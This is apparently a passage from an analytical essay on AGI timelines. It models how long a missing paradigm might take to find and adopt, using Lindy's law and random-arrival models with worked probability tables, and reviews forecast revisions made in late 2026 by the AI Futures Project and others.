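A search that stopped at 100,000 examples would discard the second learner, which overtakes the first at about a million examples and is much better at 100 million. More capable agents could help by choosing experiments more carefully and by noticing that the second learner's loss is falling more steeply. Thinking faster wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to pay for the longer run.

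Computing power therefore limits how much AI can speed up a search, even if AI does all the thinking. The limit is tighter for some kinds of structure than for others. A better prior for learning from a few examples should take little compute to detect, since its advantage appears after a few examples. Structure that helps only in a very large system, or only alongside other parts, could take as much compute to test as a frontier model takes to train.

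### Whether AI could originate a new paradigm

The most fundamental doubt is whether AI can have the kind of idea the search requires. Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current AI predicts well within an existing framework, whereas scientific revolutions replace the framework.

One of its examples is the physician William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London. He found that they were more common on low ground, which he blamed on bad air collecting there. The real reason was that the low districts were near the contaminated Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records might have predicted deaths even better than he did, but it could not have found the true cause because the records were organised around air.

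The essay also describes an early attempt to automate discovery. In the late 1970s Doug Lenat, who later founded Cyc, wrote the Automated Mathematician, a program that combined and varied simple concepts and kept whatever looked interesting. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. But many of its discoveries were already implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program.

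This argument is stronger against a system trained on one set of records than against a language model. Farr's data contained only one way of describing disease, but a language model is trained on text about many frameworks, including discarded ones. The essay itself says that Darwin took ideas from Lyell's geology and from Malthus's work on competition for resources. A model trained on both writers' work is well placed to make that kind of connection, though it would also have to identify this connection, out of thousands, as worth pursuing.

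Recognising a better paradigm is harder to automate, because a new paradigm may not score better at first. Hendrik Lorentz's and Albert Einstein's theories explained the known experiments on light about equally well. Lorentz kept the ether, the invisible medium through which light was thought to travel, and said that objects moving through it shrink. Einstein's theory didn't need the ether. A search that scored theories only by how well they fitted the data could not have chosen between the two. One that also penalised complexity might have ranked Einstein's higher, but his theory's greatest advantage was what physicists later did with it, including discovering that mass and energy are equivalent.

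AI research is easier to automate than physics in one respect, because researchers can compare two theories of how to learn by building both learners and seeing which does better. The transformer, for example, gained recognition quickly because it immediately beat earlier translation systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects a new architecture to improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on their predecessors, and proposes using AI to help find it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, presents this as a retreat from Altman's earlier claim to know how to build AGI. Even if it is, someone can agree with Marcus that scaling is not enough and still expect machines to find much of what is missing.

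Some good ideas in AI have been harder to recognise than the transformer. During the 1990s and 2000s, other methods often matched or beat neural networks on the datasets and computers of the time, and most researchers lost interest in neural networks. An automated search that scored learners under those conditions would probably have dropped deep networks too. A small group of people kept working on them for reasons that no benchmark captured, and good benchmark results came later. If the structure that AGI needs is as easy to recognise as the transformer, AI systems should shorten the search a great deal. The premise that machines won't help with the search is most plausible if that structure is more like neural networks in 1995, when people had to believe in the idea for years before it produced strong results.

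## How long a missing idea would delay AGI

Suppose scaling isn't enough and AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet. AGI is then far off only if people will take decades to find the idea (the slow-discovery premise) or many years after that to turn it into AGI (the slow-uptake premise). Both premises concern waiting times, so we can put rough numbers on them.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post from May 2026, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never be AGI, and asks how big a new idea the field would need. He lists six past landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. Yann LeCun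 and Gary Marcus would also keep deep learning in some form. So Alexander considers two cases, a missing idea as big as the transformer and one as big as deep learning.

He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important idea in about nine years. Deep learning is 16 years old, so an idea as important as deep learning should take about 16. He also gives a 25% chance that the idea will come much sooner, within three years if it is comparable to the transformer and within five if it is comparable to deep learning. People who think language models are enough to reach AGI expect it about that soon.

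### Where Alexander's figures come from

Alexander doesn't derive these numbers, but they follow from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the gap between the last big advance and the next. Suppose the whole gap lasts *T* years and *a* of them have passed. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, then *a*/*T* is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than *t* years if *T* is more than *a* + *t*, which is the same as saying that *a*/*T* is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). Therefore

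P(wait longer than *t*) = *a*/(*a* + *t*)

The table applies this formula to four of the landmarks on his list.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
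| Multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander uses the 25% column to argue that a missing idea is no excuse for ignoring AGI. But the last column, which comes from the same formula, supports the sceptic. It gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another idea like the transformer, and more than 48 for another like deep learning. The chance that the idea won't come before 2100 is 11% in the first case and 18% in the second. Anyone who relies on the formula should therefore not be confident either that the idea will come soon or that it will come late. Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than Lindy's law predicts, because the field is growing and AI systems will help with the research.

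In an earlier exchange with Alexander, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus argued that it probably does. His more recent estimate that the remaining problems will take at least a decade fits Alexander's formula quite well. The formula gives a 47% chance of waiting more than ten years for an idea like the transformer and a 62% chance for one like deep learning.

### Which past advance to count from

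The waits in the table are proportional to the age of the reference event, so the choice of event largely determines the answer. A sceptic could argue that deep learning only made an old kind of network work better, and that the missing idea is as big as the multilayer perceptron. The median wait would then be 59 years. Someone who thinks the missing idea is a compact bias, like attention, would count from 2017.

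The list itself is also debatable. Someone using the formula in 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, would have given a 50% chance that the next landmark would come by 1985. On Alexander's list it came in 2010, and she would have given a delay that long about a one-in-five chance. But he leaves out backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a network's connections, which became popular in 1986. Adding it splits the 43-year gap into gaps of 19 and 24 years.

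People also draw up such lists in hindsight. In 2017 the transformer looked like a better way to translate, and only later work showed how much else it could do. The missing idea for AGI may likewise have been published already. If so, the remaining delay is the time it takes someone to recognise its importance and make it work.

A more serious problem for Alexander is that his formula estimates the wait for *some* advance as big as the transformer, while the sceptic thinks AGI needs a *particular* structure. The next great idea might cut the compute needed for training by a factor of ten without giving machines whatever infants have. Alexander's estimate applies to AGI only if the next big idea happens to be the missing one.

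Alexander also argues that a missing idea might cause hardly any delay. New paradigms have often arrived when an old method stopped improving, and have allowed scaling to continue. AI companies have little reason to risk money on alternatives while language models keep getting better. Alexander expects that if progress stalled, there would be a few months of confusion while the companies tried out ideas they already had, before progress resumed at its old rate.

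This could happen, but only if one of those ideas works. Some technologies have reached a limit and stayed there. Apart from Concorde, airliners have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s, though manufacturers had a strong incentive to find something better and plenty of proposals. AI researchers can test ideas more quickly and cheaply than aircraft makers can, but that helps less if the missing parts only work together.

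### Ideas that arrive at random

A second model makes it easier to study the case where AGI needs several ideas. Suppose ideas of the necessary kind arrive at random, one every nine years on average, and that a long wait doesn't change how likely the next one is. The chance that none arrives in *t* years is then e^(−*t*/9). The numbers in this model are illustrations, not estimates.

If AGI needs one missing idea, there is a 67% chance that it arrives within ten years. The chance is about 30% if AGI needs two ideas in sequence and about 10% if it needs three. The median waits are 6, 15 and 24 years. For the seven discoveries that Marcus once imagined, the median would be 60 years. Doubling the rate of the search would halve all of these waits and give the same 67%, 30% and 10% chances within five years.

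If only one in three big ideas supplies what AGI needs, the model gives an average wait of 27 years for the right one, and the chance of having it within ten years falls from 67% to 31%. But researchers may be able to look for several ideas at the same time. If three separate searches each take nine years on average, the chance that all three succeed within ten years is 30%, three times as high as when the ideas have to come one after another.

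The two models are closely related. In the second, we know that ideas arrive once every nine years on average. Suppose instead that the rate could be anything, and that we judge each rate only by how well it fits the fact that nothing has arrived for nine years. Averaging over all the rates then gives Alexander's formula exactly. The chance of getting *k* ideas within *t* years becomes

(*t*/(*a* + *t*))^*k*

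This gives a 53% chance that one missing idea arrives within ten years, 28% for two and 15% for three. Not knowing the rate lowers the estimated chance for one idea, because the true rate may be very low, but raises it for three, because the true rate may be very high.

A forecast of AGI also has to allow for the possibility that scale is enough and no new idea is necessary. Let *q* be the probability of that, and suppose that if scale is enough, AGI will certainly arrive within ten years. If the last idea takes *L* years to turn into AGI, then

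P(AGI within 10 years) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × P(enough ideas within 10 − *L* years)

Suppose *q* is 30%, AGI otherwise needs two ideas in sequence, one idea arrives every nine years on average, and *L* is two years. The probability of AGI within ten years is then 46%. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Values tried | Chance of AGI within 10 years |
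|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that scale is enough | 30% | 10% and 60% | 30% and 69% |
| Ideas needed otherwise | 2 | 3 and 1 | 34% and 71% |
| Average time between ideas | 9 years | 18 and 4.5 years | 35% and 67% |
| Time from last idea to AGI | 2 years | 5 and 0 years | 38% and 51% |

The chance that scale is enough has the largest effect, at 39 percentage points, followed closely by the number of ideas needed, at 37. Uptake has the smallest effect, at 13 or 14 points. Different ranges could change this order, but a few years' delay in uptake will rarely matter as much as whether AGI needs new ideas, and how many.

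The effect of *q* also depends on how many ideas AGI needs. Raising *q* from 10% to 60% adds 21 points to the forecast if AGI needs only one idea, but 47 points if it needs three, because the route through new ideas is then so slow that nearly all the chance of early AGI comes from scale.

Suppose a sceptic is certain that scale will fail and that AGI needs three missing ideas. With the other inputs at their starting values, she should give AGI a 6% chance of arriving within ten years. That chance rises to 26% if AI doubles the rate of the search for those ideas, and to 69% if AI quadruples it. So even if she is right about the three ideas, her forecast depends heavily on how much AI speeds up the search.

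### Whether big ideas are getting rarer

Both models base the pace of future progress on the past, but one objection is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers as they grow, and that the two effects usually cancel out. He cites no study for this, but computer chips are a good example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling only because companies hired so many more people.

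The number of AI researchers has grown very fast, but this helps less in finding a missing idea if, as Alexander himself says, companies won't pursue new paradigms while language models are improving. Most of the new researchers would then be working on language models. They might find the missing idea by accident, but the number of people looking for it could be growing slowly. If scaling stalled, companies would move researchers to new paradigms, and the search would speed up.

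Growth in computing power may also slow. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander mentions a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 that could slow progress on algorithms as well as scaling. Rapidly growing computing power contributed to the past decade's progress, so a forecast based on that decade will be too optimistic if that growth stops.

Progress may not depend on rare, big ideas. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarises a 2013 study by Katja Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that added up to fairly smooth progress. She warned that these figures were probably optimistic, since people tend to measure progress in areas where it is fast.

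If AGI needs many small improvements, its date should be easier to predict than if it needs a single idea. Suppose it needs 90 improvements, which arrive at random, ten a year on average. They will take nine years, give or take about one. A single idea that takes nine years on average has a 25% chance of arriving in under three years and a 25% chance of taking more than 12. So a sceptic who thinks AGI is missing a long list of minor structures might correctly expect a delay but overestimate its length.

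Language models seem to have depended more on a few big changes. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training more than 10,000 times as efficient over ten years, while the amount of computation grew 10-million-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines which improvements were responsible. Those that save the same proportion of computation at every scale explained only a minor share of the gain. Most of the gain the paper could explain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows as models get larger.

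This finding supports both sides. If one idea can produce most of a decade's progress in efficiency, AGI may need only one or two more such ideas. But the finding also suggests that the many smaller ideas researchers published in those years could not together have replaced the transformer. Someone who judges progress by the number of papers or researchers could easily overestimate how fast the field is approaching the next idea of that size.

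### From a new idea to a working system

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT more than five years later, in November 2022. Alexander argues that a new paradigm need not take as long to produce results, because companies spent most of that time scaling up and wouldn't have to do so again. If someone found a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

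He is partly right. OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. But ChatGPT took another two and a half years, during which OpenAI worked out how to use human feedback to turn a model that predicts text into one that answers questions helpfully. Alexander lists this as a separate landmark. By his account, then, the transformer needed a second advance, as well as scale, before it became a successful product, and a new paradigm might need one too.

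Reasoning models, which date from late 2024, spread faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted straight and upward-bending curves to past results on four measures of AI ability, then compared how well each curve predicted results not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the measures and attributed it to reasoning models, so their effect on the trend was clear within about 18 months. But developers could apply the idea to language models they already had. A structure that a system must have from the start of training, or one that works only in robots, would probably take longer.

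Existing computing power shortens the wait only if there is enough of it for the new idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what would happen if AI produced much better algorithms very quickly. In the usual model, capability equals the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the amount of training computation, so better algorithms always help. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which they help only up to a limit set by computation. If algorithms are at level 50 and computation at level 100, doubling the quality of the algorithms doubles capability, but doubling it again achieves nothing until developers have more computation. A missing structure that works only at very large scales could also have to wait for more computation, even if somebody found it tomorrow.

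This evidence, which comes from only two ideas, suggests that uptake would take between one and six years. The sceptic's forecast of distant AGI requires a delay of decades, so slow uptake can't do much to support it if the missing idea is discovered early.

Slow adoption by businesses may matter a great deal to workers, but it can't be a reason to expect AGI later, because it starts after AGI arrives. It is sometimes confused with slow uptake of a missing idea. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and estimates how long AI will then take to actually do half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten, partly because personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were invaluable.

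### How forecasters changed their dates in late 2026

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. It has since revised its forecasts several times. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

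The forecast dates then moved back towards the present. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). The group defines the arrival of an automated coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly earlier dates still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They had also begun to base their model on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what length of task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace them.

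The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

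METR's figures surprised the group, which reads them as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one.

The group reached its new dates in several ways. For example, it extended the recent trend in AI's "research taste", meaning how well a system chooses what to try, and got the second half of 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave the middle of 2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. These methods mostly agree, but several of them rely on the same evidence from one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

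In December 2025 the group had moved its dates later because it expected less help from AI, and in November 2026 it moved them much earlier because METR's evidence suggested more. The assumption about machine help therefore accounts for much of the change in both directions. None of these revisions depended on a discovery about what infants know or what structure AGI requires. A trend in research taste also can't show whether a system will need an idea outside everything it has learned, so a sceptic can accept the trend and still doubt that it will continue all the way to AGI.

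Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, thinks these trends are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he checks forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete against data on its everyday use inside OpenAI and Google. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and the tasks AI can complete in it are much shorter than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of tasks AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's measurements predicted.

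Naam's evidence doesn't contradict METR's, because he used little or no data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate concerned well-defined tasks. But searching for a missing idea is among the messiest kinds of work. If AI has doubled the rate of progress on tasks that a computer can grade but is improving slowly at other tasks, the rate at which people find big ideas may have risen by much less than a factor of two.

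Other forecasters accept something close to the absence premise and still expect AGI soon. Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that he expects superintelligence by 2030.

Three days later Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But Erdil also gives a probability of about 20% that rapidly accelerating progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median is 14 years away, which is long by the standards of late 2026, but he does not think AGI is far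 off in the sense the sceptic needs, because he sees about a 20% chance of it within roughly two years.
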